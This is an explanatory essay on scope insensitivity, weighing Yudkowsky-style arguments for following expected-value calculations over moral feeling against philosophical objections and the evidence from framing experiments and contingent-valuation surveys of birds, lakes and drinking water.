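# Whether scope insensitivity justifies overriding moral intuition with expected-value calculation

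## What is scope insensitivity, and what does calculating expected value involve?

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is the tendency for people's judgements, or the amounts they say they would pay, to change little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes greatly. *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007) popularised an example in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds as to save 200,000. Similarly, people can feel almost as strongly about one death as about a million, so anyone deciding where help should go must choose whether to act on the feeling or the number. Some effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time) and some rationalists (members of a community that grew up around the website LessWrong) say that large decisions should follow the number, even when the result feels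 wrong.

The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi wrote that he would risk his life for one suffering man, but that when he talked about nuclear war he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". The psychologist Paul Slovic (2023) quotes the remark in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay first published in 2007, as a sign of what human feeling cannot do. The remark also shows that Szent-Györgyi believed a hundred million deaths were enormously worse than one, and was complaining that his feelings did not match that belief.

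### Feelings and intuitions

A moral intuition is an impression that a case or principle is right or wrong, before any explicit argument for it. Michael Huemer (2005), in *Moral Knowledge*, defines an intuition as an initial, intellectual appearance, meaning that something seems true when a person thinks about it, without inference from other beliefs. His examples include that enjoyment is better than suffering and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit.

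An intuition in this sense is different from a belief. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* describes philosophers who have persuaded themselves that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Many of them probably still find it intuitively wrong to cut up a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. They have the intuition but don't believe it, much as someone who has measured the two lines in a visual illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer.

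Psychologists often use "intuition" more loosely. Jonathan Haidt's definition, which Slovic adopts, is "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a good or bad feeling attached. A weak pang at the news of a million deaths comes close to being an intuition in Haidt's sense, but not in Huemer's, because feeling a weak pang is different from its seeming true that a million deaths are only slightly worse than one. Hardly anyone finds that claim plausible once it is put into words. Bedke describes an intermediate view, held by Antti Kauppinen, on which moral emotions present an act as unjust in roughly the way that eyesight presents an apple as green. So even if feelings are insensitive to numbers, it doesn't follow that moral intuitions are unreliable. That conclusion also requires an account of how the feelings and the intuitions are connected, which philosophers disagree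 about.

### The calculation

The alternative to following the feeling begins with aggregation, which means adding up harms or benefits to different people to decide what is better or what to do. Expected value extends the adding to cases where nobody knows what will happen. The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value:

EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

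Here p₁ is the probability of the first outcome if one takes the option, v₁ is the value of that outcome, and so on through all n outcomes. For example, a rescue mission with a 10% chance of saving 50 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of (0.1 × 50) + (0.9 × 0), or 5 lives, so it ranks above a mission that is certain to save 4. The risky mission will save either 50 people or nobody, and the 5 is the average of those two outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

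The hard part of calculating expected value is listing the options, listing the possible outcomes of each, and assigning every outcome a probability and a value. The multiplication afterwards is easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the mathematics doesn't settle what the probabilities are. They can be objective chances, one person's degrees of confidence, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. The answer would be 5 lives whether the 10% came from the record of two hundred earlier missions or from one officer's hunch.

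Expected utility is the same sum taken over utilities, which need not rise in proportion to lives or money. The distinction goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought that a rich man would be sensible to pay 9,000 for it but a pauper would not, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has more.

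Lives can be treated the same way. Suppose someone measures the utility of a rescue by the square root of the number of people saved. They would prefer saving 4 people for certain, which has a utility of 2, to a 10% chance of saving 50, which has an expected utility of about 0.7. A second person, whose utility is simply the number of lives saved, would prefer the gamble, by 5 to 4. Both are maximising expected utility. The advice to maximise expected utility is therefore much weaker than the advice to maximise the expected number of lives saved, though the two are easily confused.

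A related point is that the calculation needs the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. Suppose staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking free and dry 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Similarly, someone who is sure that a million deaths are worse than one still has to say how much worse before the formula can be applied.

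### Four claims that people run together

The path from numb feelings to calculated decisions goes through four separate claims:

- (a) Feelings do not scale with numbers.
- (b) The value of lives saved does scale, in proportion, so that saving a thousand people is a thousand times as good as saving one.
- (c) People should rank risky options by expected value.
- (d) People should decide by explicit calculation.

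The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classical utilitarianism into eleven claims and points out that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject another. The four claims here are independent in the same way.

The first is a claim about psychology, with a good deal of evidence behind it. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, observes that people will probably not feel any difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88. He also describes a 1997 experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, in which participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to merit a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. These answers imply prices of $1,111 and $100 per life. The experiment measured stated judgements, so its result is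 not only about feelings. Participants still responded strongly to one number, the number of people at risk, as distinct from the number saved.

Does it follow that value rises in proportion to lives? Slovic recalls first seeing the curve that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew to describe how people value gains and losses, which is steep at first and then flattens. He ran to Tversky and said, "This is terrible," because the curve implied that a life loses value when other lives are also at risk. But the curve only describes what people do. Slovic found it terrible because he already believed that a person's life should not count for less when others are in danger too.

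In the earlier essay, Slovic reasons that if every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. He also presents a second model, in which large losses are disproportionately worse because they threaten the survival of a whole community. Someone who prefers this model accepts that feelings flatten but denies that value is proportional to the number of lives, and ends up even further from the numb response than someone who simply multiplies. One can also reject proportionality by refusing to add value across people. The *Consequentialism* entry mentions theorists who sum goods only within each person's life.

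Valuing lives proportionally also doesn't settle how to treat risk. A coastguard officer might agree that saving fifty people is exactly fifty times as good as saving one, and still send the boat that is certain to save four over the boat that might save fifty but has a 90% chance of saving nobody. The officer may want to avoid that 90% chance, and need not think the later lives count for less. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's survey of rival theories, lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, and imprecise probabilities.

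Psychology bears directly only on the claim about feelings. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility notes that the theory often predicts people's choices badly, which leaves open whether people ought to choose as it recommends. Similarly, showing that people don't respond in proportion to numbers doesn't establish that they should. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that attempts to discredit one family of moral intuitions with findings about the brain face a fundamental dilemma. Part of the problem, as Bedke explains, is that a researcher who objects that an intuition responds to a morally irrelevant factor has already taken a view about which factors are relevant, and that view didn't come from a brain scan or survey.

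The complaint about scope insensitivity is that people neglect a factor that matters. Nearly everyone will grant that numbers matter in some way, so the weak form of the moral premise needs little defence. The strong form, that value rises in exact proportion to the numbers, is the second claim on the list and needs its own defence. Psychological evidence can still bear on it indirectly. If someone denies proportionality only because of an intuition about an enormous number, evidence that such intuitions are unreliable weakens their reason for denying it. Facts about what people do well and badly also bear on the last of the four claims, about explicit calculation.

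### A criterion and a procedure

A criterion of what is best is a standard that makes one option better than another, while a decision procedure is a method people use to choose. The *Consequentialism* entry illustrates the difference with golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but a golfer does not compute forces before a shot. Investing is perhaps a closer comparison. Total return is the criterion of a good stock investment, but an ordinary saver may do best by buying an index fund rather than trying to pick winners.

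Utilitarians have mostly offered their principle as a criterion of right action rather than a method for making decisions. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed summing pleasures and pains, did not expect anyone to do the sum before every moral judgement. Henry Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the standard need not be the end people consciously aim at. Calculating takes time, and people miscalculate, sometimes in their own favour, so a utilitarian should not calculate when trying to would make things go worse. R. M. Hare suggested that most people should usually follow their moral intuitions, since he thought these had evolved to produce good results in the circumstances people are likely to meet.

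Someone can therefore consistently believe that the best rescue is the one with the highest expected value and still tell the lifeboat crew to follow the drill. Conversely, a safety regulator might calculate everything explicitly but then apply a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of using expected value.

Some critics object that the distinction leaves the criterion with no practical force, since people end up ignoring it whenever they make a real decision. The usual reply is that the criterion still helps in choosing between procedures. That seems right, but it weakens the case for calculating everywhere, because whether to calculate then depends on how well calculation has worked for each kind of decision. The most defensible version of the claim therefore limits explicit calculation to choices such as a charity's annual budget or a government's health policy, where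 the stakes justify the effort, there is time to check the sums, and large numbers are involved. *Scope Insensitivity* ends by urging altruists to think with the part of the brain that handles the zeroes, and that advice is most plausible for choices of this kind.

### What it means to override an intuition

Suppose a health board can close a small ward in a remote town and spend the money on vaccinations that would save ten times as many lives. Closing the ward has the higher expected value, but it seems wrong to one board member because the board promised the town that the ward would stay. The member could respond in three different ways that might each be called overriding the intuition.

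One option is for the member to give the intuition no weight and vote for whatever the calculation favors. This is in the spirit of the slogan "shut up and multiply". According to the slogan's page on the LessWrong Wiki, a feeling of discomfort "isn't even a feather in the scales" when a life is at stake. This position is hard to defend because it requires that the intuition carry no information about what the board should do.

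The member could instead accept the intuition but judge that other reasons outweigh it. The promise is a real reason to keep the ward open, but the vaccinations are a stronger reason to close it. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher whose work Bedke summarises, thought of duties in this way. He held that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, but that when duties conflict a person has to judge which is weightier. A board that reasons like this may close the ward and still owe the town something, such as transport to the next hospital. It doesn't need a theory of bias to reach that decision, because it accepts that the intuition was accurate about the promise.

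Or the member could treat the intuition as one piece of evidence about whether closing the ward is right. The intuition may be misleading, but it may also reveal an error elsewhere. For example, the calculation may have left out what a broken promise does to the town's trust in doctors, and should then be redone. Huemer distinguishes two grounds for doubting an intuition, which are evidence against the thing that seemed true and evidence that the intuition itself was unreliable. Scope insensitivity can only be evidence of unreliability. It casts doubt on any impression that the two groups of patients matter about equally, because that is an impression of size, but it has no obvious bearing on whether promises are binding.

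The calculation needs to be tested in the same way, since it rests on premises that somebody finds obvious. Bedke reports that Sidgwick thought it self-evident that everyone's good matters equally. Anyone who treats intuitions as evidence must also consider how reliable this one is compared with the intuition it is supposed to overrule.

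## What is the argument for trusting arithmetic over feeling?

The popular form of the argument comes from a few blog essays. Eliezer Yudkowsky, around whose writing the LessWrong community formed, published *Scope Insensitivity* in 2007, then *Circular Altruism* and *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* in 2008. Nate Soares gave a more personal version in *On caring* (2014), on his blog Minding Our Way. Neither writer lists his premises, so readers have to infer them.

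When people are asked how much they would pay to save birds from oil, they picture one exhausted bird, which stirs much the same feeling whether the question mentions 2,000 birds or 200,000. *Scope Insensitivity* presents this account, known as valuation by prototype, alongside a rival one in which people pay just enough to feel the warm glow of having done their duty. On either account, the number of birds barely affects how people arrive at their answer. If they ignore the number, their answer is no evidence that the extra 198,000 birds are worth nothing.

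### Four hundred lives, or a 90% chance of five hundred

"Circular Altruism" applies the same diagnosis to decisions under risk. Its opening example also appears in *Feeling Moral*, the later book version on the site Read the Sequences. Something is killing people, and there are only enough resources for one of two plans. If 500 people are in danger, each plan has two equivalent descriptions:

| | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths |
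|---|---|---|
| Certain plan | 400 people live | 100 people die |
| Gamble | 90% chance that 500 live, 10% chance that nobody does | 90% chance that nobody dies, 10% chance that 500 do |

The gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 500, or 450 lives saved, against 400 for the certain plan. Yudkowsky writes that most people choose the certain plan under the first wording, a choice he calls foolish, but that a majority takes the gamble under the second. He imagines an indignant speech for each choice, one against gambling with lives and one against condemning a hundred people to certain death. The plans are the same under both wordings, so each speech would fit both. He concludes that people are reacting to how comfortable a plan feels, and that lives matter far more than comfort.

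Comparing 450 with 400 assumes that the last life saved adds as much value as the first, which he mentions only in passing. The gamble can still come out ahead if each additional life adds somewhat less value. Someone who valued a rescue at the square root of the number of lives saved would score the certain plan at 20 and the gamble at about 20.1, and so would narrowly prefer the gamble, as he does. To prefer the certain plan, a person would have to think the value of each additional life falls faster than that, or separately dislike the 10% chance of saving nobody.

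Yudkowsky gives no data for these particular plans. The pattern comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read it described as "400 people will die". David Mandel objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the switch sensible. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson added the word "exactly" to the options, with about 98 people in each condition, and still found that the wording had a strong effect.

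Other replications have had mixed results. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, gave a COVID version to 1,000 Americans in 2020 and found a gap of only about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the other replications from that year did find the effect, and an earlier project by 36 teams had found it at between half and two-thirds of its original size. So the effect is probably real, but smaller than in the 1981 results.

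The two programmes in the 1981 problem have the same expected value, so neither choice is an arithmetical mistake. Gaines calls risk aversion a taste and says the only inconsistency is in how people respond to the wording. Yudkowsky's example requires a gamble that is better in expectation. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested one with about 900 Chinese participants. A drug could either protect the health of ten sick children for certain or give a 25% chance of protecting every sick child. There were 32, 40 or 48 sick children in total, so the gamble would protect 8, 10 or 12 in expectation.

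That variation made no significant difference to people's choices, but the wording did. When the gamble was worth 12 children, 50% took it if the options described children saved and 70% if they described children harmed. When it was worth 8, the figures were 44% and 70%. The gap between wordings disappeared when Zhou and colleagues left out the gamble's zero outcome. This suggests that people were comparing "some saved" with "perhaps none saved" and hardly using the numbers.

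These results support the claim that people don't multiply, but they don't show what people should choose once they do. Anyone whose answers flip has to change one of them to be consistent, but taking the certain plan both times would also be consistent. Yudkowsky needs further arguments to show that people should follow expected value.

### The eight sick children

One of these arguments starts from a study of donations, which *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* takes from Slovic. People gave more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, though the treatment cost the same in both cases. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the brain can't multiply by eight. He finds this simpler than the view that each child's good fortune counts for less when other children share in it. The world already contains more than a billion other children, and on that view they should have made the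 single child count for less too. It would also be strange if one more happy child made the world significantly better and the next seven made it somewhat worse.

The original study is more complicated than the version in the essay. In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) gave 153 students in Jerusalem the chance to donate toward a drug from the 20 shekels they had just earned. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels, whether it would save one child or eight. When the students saw names, ages and a photograph, they gave an average of 10.7 shekels for the single child and 5.0 for the group. Without those details, the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, students who had to choose between one identified child and a group of seven gave more to the group (5.3 shekels) than to the single child (2.3).

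So people who see both options side by side don't act as if one child mattered more than seven. That is evidence that the donations reflect a mistake rather than an insight, though "can't multiply" doesn't quite describe the mistake. The single child drew more money because donors saw a face, and simply comparing the options removed that advantage. The finding is also fragile. When researchers closely repeated an earlier version of the study with 1,835 Americans and hypothetical donations, neither the number of children nor the identifying details affected what people offered. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with that result, because offering the same amount for eight children as for one is still scope insensitivity.

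### Why three lives are one and one and one

The central moral premise, which might be called background independence, is that the worth of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people exist or how well they are doing. If saving one more person has the same value v whether nobody else has been saved or a million people have, then n rescues are worth n × v. Yudkowsky writes this as 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. This premise lets the argument conclude that value rises in exact proportion to the number of lives saved, not only that saving more lives is better.

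Yudkowsky's *One Life Against the World* (2007) tries to illustrate the premise that saving a second life matters as much as saving the first. Two deaf children are asleep on a railway line. A man drags one of them clear, then stands by as the train approaches the other, reasoning that he has already done something unimaginably good by saving a life. He should obviously go back, so the second child's life still matters a great deal, but the example can't by itself show that the two lives count exactly equally in a sum.

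In the same essay, Yudkowsky goes further and argues that when lives are at stake, people have a duty to maximise rather than stop at good enough. He thinks someone who knowingly saves one person when they could have saved two is as damned as a murderer. Background independence doesn't imply either claim, because a person could accept that two lives are worth twice as much as one and still think that people are sometimes free to do less than the best.

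Philosophers call a more general form of the premise separability. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, describe a theory as separable if facts about the existing population never affect which of two additions to it is better. The usual argument for separability is that the alternatives have odd consequences. For example, if the best population is the one with the highest average welfare, then whether it is good to have a baby today depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Separability between every pair of people, together with some other plausible assumptions, leads to a family of theories, including total utilitarianism, that add up value across people.

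Tarsney and colleagues note that someone who cares about inequality within a community may think the value of adding a person depends on how that person's neighbours are doing. This view also violates separability, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting the Egyptians is. Slovic's second model, in which large losses are worse than proportional because they threaten a whole community, can be defended in the same way. Background independence is therefore most convincing for unconnected strangers, and less so for the last members of a people or the residents of one town.

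### Consistency across repeated choices

Suppose a donor has $100. Five efforts would each save 5,000 lives for $20, and a sixth would save 50,000 for the full $100. A donor who feels the same about 5,000 lives as about 50,000 will be pleased with each of the small efforts, and will end up saving 25,000 people instead of 50,000. Yudkowsky adds that the loss is the same if different people make the choices. Anyone who thinks it better to save 50,000 lives than 25,000 has a reason not to choose by that feeling.

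This is a serious problem for anyone who applies a flattening curve to each decision separately. If the donor scores each effort by the square root of the number of people it saves, the five small efforts total about 354 and the large one scores about 224, so the donor picks the plan that saves half as many people. The natural fix is to apply the curve to the total number of people saved by everyone, but that brings back the problem of background independence.

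In the earlier rescue choice, with nobody else saved, the square-root measure favours saving 4 people for certain over a 10% chance of saving 50. If 10,000 people have already been saved on another continent, the same measure favours the gamble, because the curve is almost straight at that point. Which boat the coastguard should send would therefore depend on how many people had been saved far away. Some flattening curves, such as exponential ones, avoid this result, so it doesn't prove that value is proportional to the number of people saved, but it does make the square root hard to defend.

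The argument also applies to gambles. If a health agency chose a hundred times between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with independent results, always gambling would save 45,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for always choosing certainty. The chance that gambling would save fewer people is only about one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky treats the long run as an aid to thought and believes that the right answer is the same for a single choice. He refers to proofs that people who handle uncertainty in other ways can reason their way into a certain loss. A cautious person might reply that repetition favours gambling because it nearly eliminates the risk, and that a single choice has no later rounds to make up for a bad outcome. This reply doesn't apply to the donor example, where nothing is uncertain, so the example supports counting lives more firmly than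 it supports multiplying them by probabilities.

### Where to go and how to get there

Yudkowsky separates intuitions about goals from intuitions about how to achieve them. Wanting as many people as possible to survive is a goal. Preferring a plan with a certain outcome, or five small efforts over one large one, is a judgement about means, and it can be mistaken even by the person's own standards. He thinks that intuitions about goals are open to argument, but that intuitions about means are much less trustworthy because they change so easily with wording. On this view, a person can set aside their preference for certainty without giving up anything they care about.

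It is hard to tell which intuitions are about routes. The health board's promise to the remote town concerned how the board may act, but a member who wants to keep it hasn't miscalculated how to save the most lives. Yudkowsky grants that the journey sometimes matters in itself. He would rather people composed music than unthinking programs did, so that someone has the joy of composing. But he says that when lives are at stake, saving them is more important than any particular ritual for doing so. That may be right, but it is a moral claim, and experiments about wording give no evidence for or against it.

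The arithmetic also requires that lives and other goods can be traded off against one another. *Feeling Moral* describes a government agency that rejected a report on a cost-effective life-saving project on the grounds that nobody can put a dollar value on human life, and then did not carry out the project. Yudkowsky gives no source for the story. His everyday example is a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant, when the same money spent on mosquito nets could prevent some 200 children from dying of malaria. A donor who refuses to compare the two is still choosing between them.

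He also argues against giving lives absolute priority over everything else, using a point from the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must put preventing harm to humans ahead of their other laws. If that priority were strict, some tiny difference in the risk of harm would settle every decision, and the other laws would never affect the robots' behavior. Similarly, people who say that no amount of money is worth a life will drive an extra mile to save $10, despite the small risk of a fatal crash.

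### Correcting intuitions with other intuitions

This argument still relies on moral intuition. Paul Gowder objected that utilitarianism depends on intuition just as much as choosing dust specks in an enormous number of eyes over one person's torture does, and that Yudkowsky had not argued for the utilitarian intuitions he appealed to. Yudkowsky agreed that there is nothing but intuition to argue from. He counts even the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B" as an intuition, one that still seems right after people have examined it.

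He describes morality as "renormalizing" intuition. People have intuitions about particular cases, and reflective intuitions about how to settle conflicts between cases and build general principles. He argues that someone without any intuitions would be no better than a rock, but that someone who kept every specific intuition and refused to use the reflective ones would have contradictory preferences, like "a grunting caveperson running in circles". So when the feeling that a million deaths are about as bad as a thousand conflicts with the conviction that each person counts, he uses one intuition to correct another by siding with the conviction.

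This makes the view more reasonable than the slogan suggests. *Feeling Moral* gives discomfort with a calculation almost no weight, whereas on the later essay's view, we need a reason each time we side with the reflective intuition. There is a good reason to do so when numbers are involved, because the reaction to a specific case changes with a photograph or a choice of words. But Yudkowsky doesn't show that general principles win every conflict. They can also be wrong, and a strong reaction to a particular case is one of the main ways people find that out.

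### Daniel and the oiled birds

Soares applies the method to a single person's concern. He writes that his "care-o-meter" was built for about 150 people, so it can't register billions. Saving the world would probably feel about as good as saving one life. Caring about large problems then has to mean acting on their actual size without a feeling to match, much as courage means doing the right thing while afraid.

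His example in *On caring* is Daniel, a student who meets a fundraiser after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel imagines a single bird flopping towards him on the beach and decides that he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay $3 for someone else to. He knows that his feelings won't scale, so he multiplies by the thousands of birds in the spill. He concludes that saving them is worth at least two months' hard work or $50,000 to him, which is $3 each for nearly 17,000 birds.

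Daniel doesn't pay it. Once he has multiplied for birds, he has to do the same for hunger, disease, war and the future of humanity, and the total is far more than he has. Any $3 he spends on a bird can't go to something more urgent, so he is no longer willing to save even the first bird at that price. Soares says the reason is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money, and that the bird is still worth more than many things that cost $3.

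Daniel therefore learns from the multiplication how large a problem is, but he needs to compare it with other problems before he knows what to do about it. The method also relies heavily on the $3. Soares trusts that feeling because people's reactions are at their best with small numbers, but it is still a feeling, and multiplying it by 17,000 multiplies any error in it by the same amount. Daniel could instead have scaled his concern down and decided that he had never cared $3 about one bird, which would be equally consistent with the arithmetic.

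### The argument in steps

Slovic drew a different practical lesson from the same kind of evidence. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, an excerpt from his 2007 essay, he concludes that moral feelings alone can't be relied on to produce action against genocide, and that we must therefore rely on moral argument and international law. That response doesn't require calculating expected values. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires several more premises, most of which would be needed even if people's feelings scaled perfectly.

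1. People's feelings and quick choices respond weakly, if at all, to the number of lives at stake. (Empirical.)
2. Saving one more life is worth the same however many other people exist or have already been saved. (Moral.)
3. Saving n lives is therefore n times as good as saving one, and feelings are a poor guide to how much better one large rescue is than another. (Follows from 1 and 2.)
4. An outcome with probability p should count for exactly p times as much as the same outcome for certain. (Decision under risk.)
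5. Of two risky plans that differ only in the lives they may save, the better one has the higher expected number of lives saved. (Follows from 3 and 4.)
6. When many lives are at stake, people ought to choose the plan that is better in this sense, and neither discomfort nor a rule about means outweighs the difference. (Moral.)
7. For large decisions, explicit calculation picks out the better plan more reliably than feeling does. (Empirical.)
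8. So people making large decisions about lives should calculate, and should follow the result even when it feels wrong. (Conclusion.)

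## Do surveys about birds and lakes show that people misjudge magnitude?

The evidence people quote most often for scope insensitivity comes from surveys in which economists ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a clean lake or a flock of wild birds. Economists call this method contingent valuation, and they call the answer the person's willingness to pay. American governments can claim compensation from a company that spills oil, and these surveys are the only way to put a dollar value on the loss to people who care about a coast but never visit it. Oil companies and governments have therefore both paid for research on whether the answers mean anything.

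### Birds and shopping malls

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon funded several experiments on contingent valuation. The best known is a survey that asked shoppers in Atlanta malls how much they would pay to prevent birds from dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010, *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, a reprint of a 1992 monograph). One group read that 2,000 birds would be saved, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

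The questionnaire also described the numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population (Carson, 1997, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*). If 200,000 birds are 2% of the population, there are about ten million birds, and the smaller programmes would save 0.02% and 0.2% of them. A respondent who read only the labels would have seen two programmes that sound nearly identical and a third that sounds a few times bigger.

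Carson, who had worked on Alaska's study of the Exxon Valdez spill, also thinks a quick form in a shopping mall is a poor way to get considered answers. Another Exxon-funded team, David Schkade and John Payne, gave the same questionnaire to people who reasoned aloud in front of an interviewer. The median answers in the three groups, each of about 30 people, were $25, $30 and $50. Carson reanalysed the answers and found a statistically significant rise with the number of birds.

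People who take more care seem to notice the number, but their typical answer still only doubled for a hundred times as many birds. Carson was rebutting the claim that people are blind to quantity, and he says this kind of test can't tell us how big the difference should be.

Carson's criticism of the Ontario lakes example has the same limit. Daniel Kahneman had reported that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found that the amount for all of Ontario was about 50% higher, and that nobody had published a statistical test. Kahneman was wrong to call the difference slight, but 50% is still a small premium for protecting the lakes of a whole province.

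### Scope elasticity

To compare surveys like these we need a measure of how strongly people respond. Scope elasticity is the percentage change in willingness to pay for each one per cent change in the quantity of the good. For large changes it can be calculated from logarithms:

elasticity = ln(W₂ / W₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

W₁ and W₂ are the two payments, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the two quantities. For the birds, the elasticity is ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. An elasticity of 0 means quantity makes no difference to payments, and 1 means payments rise in proportion to quantity. For an elasticity of 1, the shoppers would have needed to offer an average of $8,000 for 200,000 birds.

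The other often-quoted result is about drinking water. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, interviewed 237 people in Herrin, a small Illinois town. Chlorinated water contains trihalomethanes, which slightly raise the risk of cancer decades later. The town could filter them out if households paid higher water bills. The interviewers used a chart of familiar risks and translated each reduction in risk into cigarettes smoked over a lifetime. On average, households would pay $3.78 a year for the smallest reduction and $15.23 for a much larger one.

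This comparison is often reported as a 600-fold increase in risk, which would make the elasticity about 0.22. Carson and Mitchell's table gives the two reductions as 0.04 and 2.43 deaths a year per 100,000 people. That is a 61-fold difference, which makes the elasticity about 0.34. Writing 0.004 for 0.04 would produce the larger ratio. The two programmes would remove 0.01 and 0.45 parts per million, a 45-fold difference that fits the smaller ratio better.

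Much of the increase came from more respondents offering to pay something. For the smallest reduction 87% offered nothing, compared with 58% for the larger one. Those who offered something therefore averaged about $29 and $36, a much smaller proportional increase than in the averages for all respondents.

In another Exxon experiment, people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one wilderness area and $78.90 to protect 57 areas with about ten times the acreage. Lopes and Kipperberg (*Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, 2020) asked 1,400 Norwegians about a yearly tax to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. The smallest spill would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the largest 400 kilometres.

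| Survey | Increase in quantity | Change in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls (means) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Norwegian oil spills | 80 times | 1,086 to 1,869 kroner | 0.12 |
| Birds, interviewer present (medians) | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| Drinking water | 61 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.34 |
| Wilderness areas | about 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 |

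The mall survey is an outlier, so quoting it alone exaggerates how little people respond to magnitude. But none of these elasticities is close to 1.

### Does a low elasticity mean that people are making a mistake?

Economic theory allows an elasticity below 1. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, summarise a result by Amiran and Hagen about people with standard preferences, who become less willing to trade money for nature as they give up more money and get more nature. For these people, the elasticity must lie between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0. It equals 1 only for someone who would keep trading at the same rate however much they had already spent.

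This shows that a consistent person could have given almost any of the answers in the table, but not that the shoppers were consistent people with unusual tastes. If we treat the three groups as one person, that person would pay 4 cents a bird for the first 2,000 birds and about 0.004 cents for each of the next 198,000, a thousandfold drop once 0.02% of the population is safe. I'm not aware of any sensible reason to value birds this way.

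Insensitivity to scope is harder to reconcile with economic theory when a survey asks about small risks to life. Carson and Mitchell note that, under expected utility theory, payments for tiny reductions in the risk of death should rise almost in proportion to the reduction, provided the sums are small relative to income. An extra $15 a year on a water bill is small enough for most households. The drinking-water survey is therefore arguably better evidence of a mistake than the bird survey, even though its elasticity is much higher.

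Each household in the survey valued three reductions in deaths, and half the households saw a set of smaller reductions. People offered $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33 deaths per 100,000 when it was the largest of their three, while others offered $15.23 for a larger reduction of 2.43 when it was the smallest of theirs. Carson and Mitchell interpret this as strategy, with people overstating the value of the option they want the town to choose. A simpler possibility is that people mistakenly set a price for each option based on whether it was the small, medium or large one in their set.

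### Counting passes and failures

Much of the literature covers only whether a survey passes a scope test, meaning that people offer to pay significantly more for the larger good. Carson lists more than 30 studies that passed with separate groups of respondents, including 19 about things that people value largely without using. He blames most failures on small samples, vague descriptions and cheap survey methods such as telephone calls.

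Later reviews were less favourable. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, reports that 27 of the 59 studies on non-use values that Burrows and colleagues reviewed in 2017 failed the same kind of test. Carson had collected passing studies to refute a claim that people are always insensitive, so his list can't be used to estimate how often surveys fail.

BP funded the book that contains the 2017 review. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, criticises the review for leaving out surveys that ask the same person about several quantities, and for counting one study as a failure when that study's abstract reports a pass. Whitehead had worked for Florida on its claim against BP, so both sides have a conflict of interest.

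A pass rate is a poor measure of how well people handle magnitude, because a small survey can miss a doubling in payments and a very large one can detect a trivial difference. The expert panel that advised the US government on these surveys in 1993 later said it had wanted responses to be plausible, which it called a judgement call.

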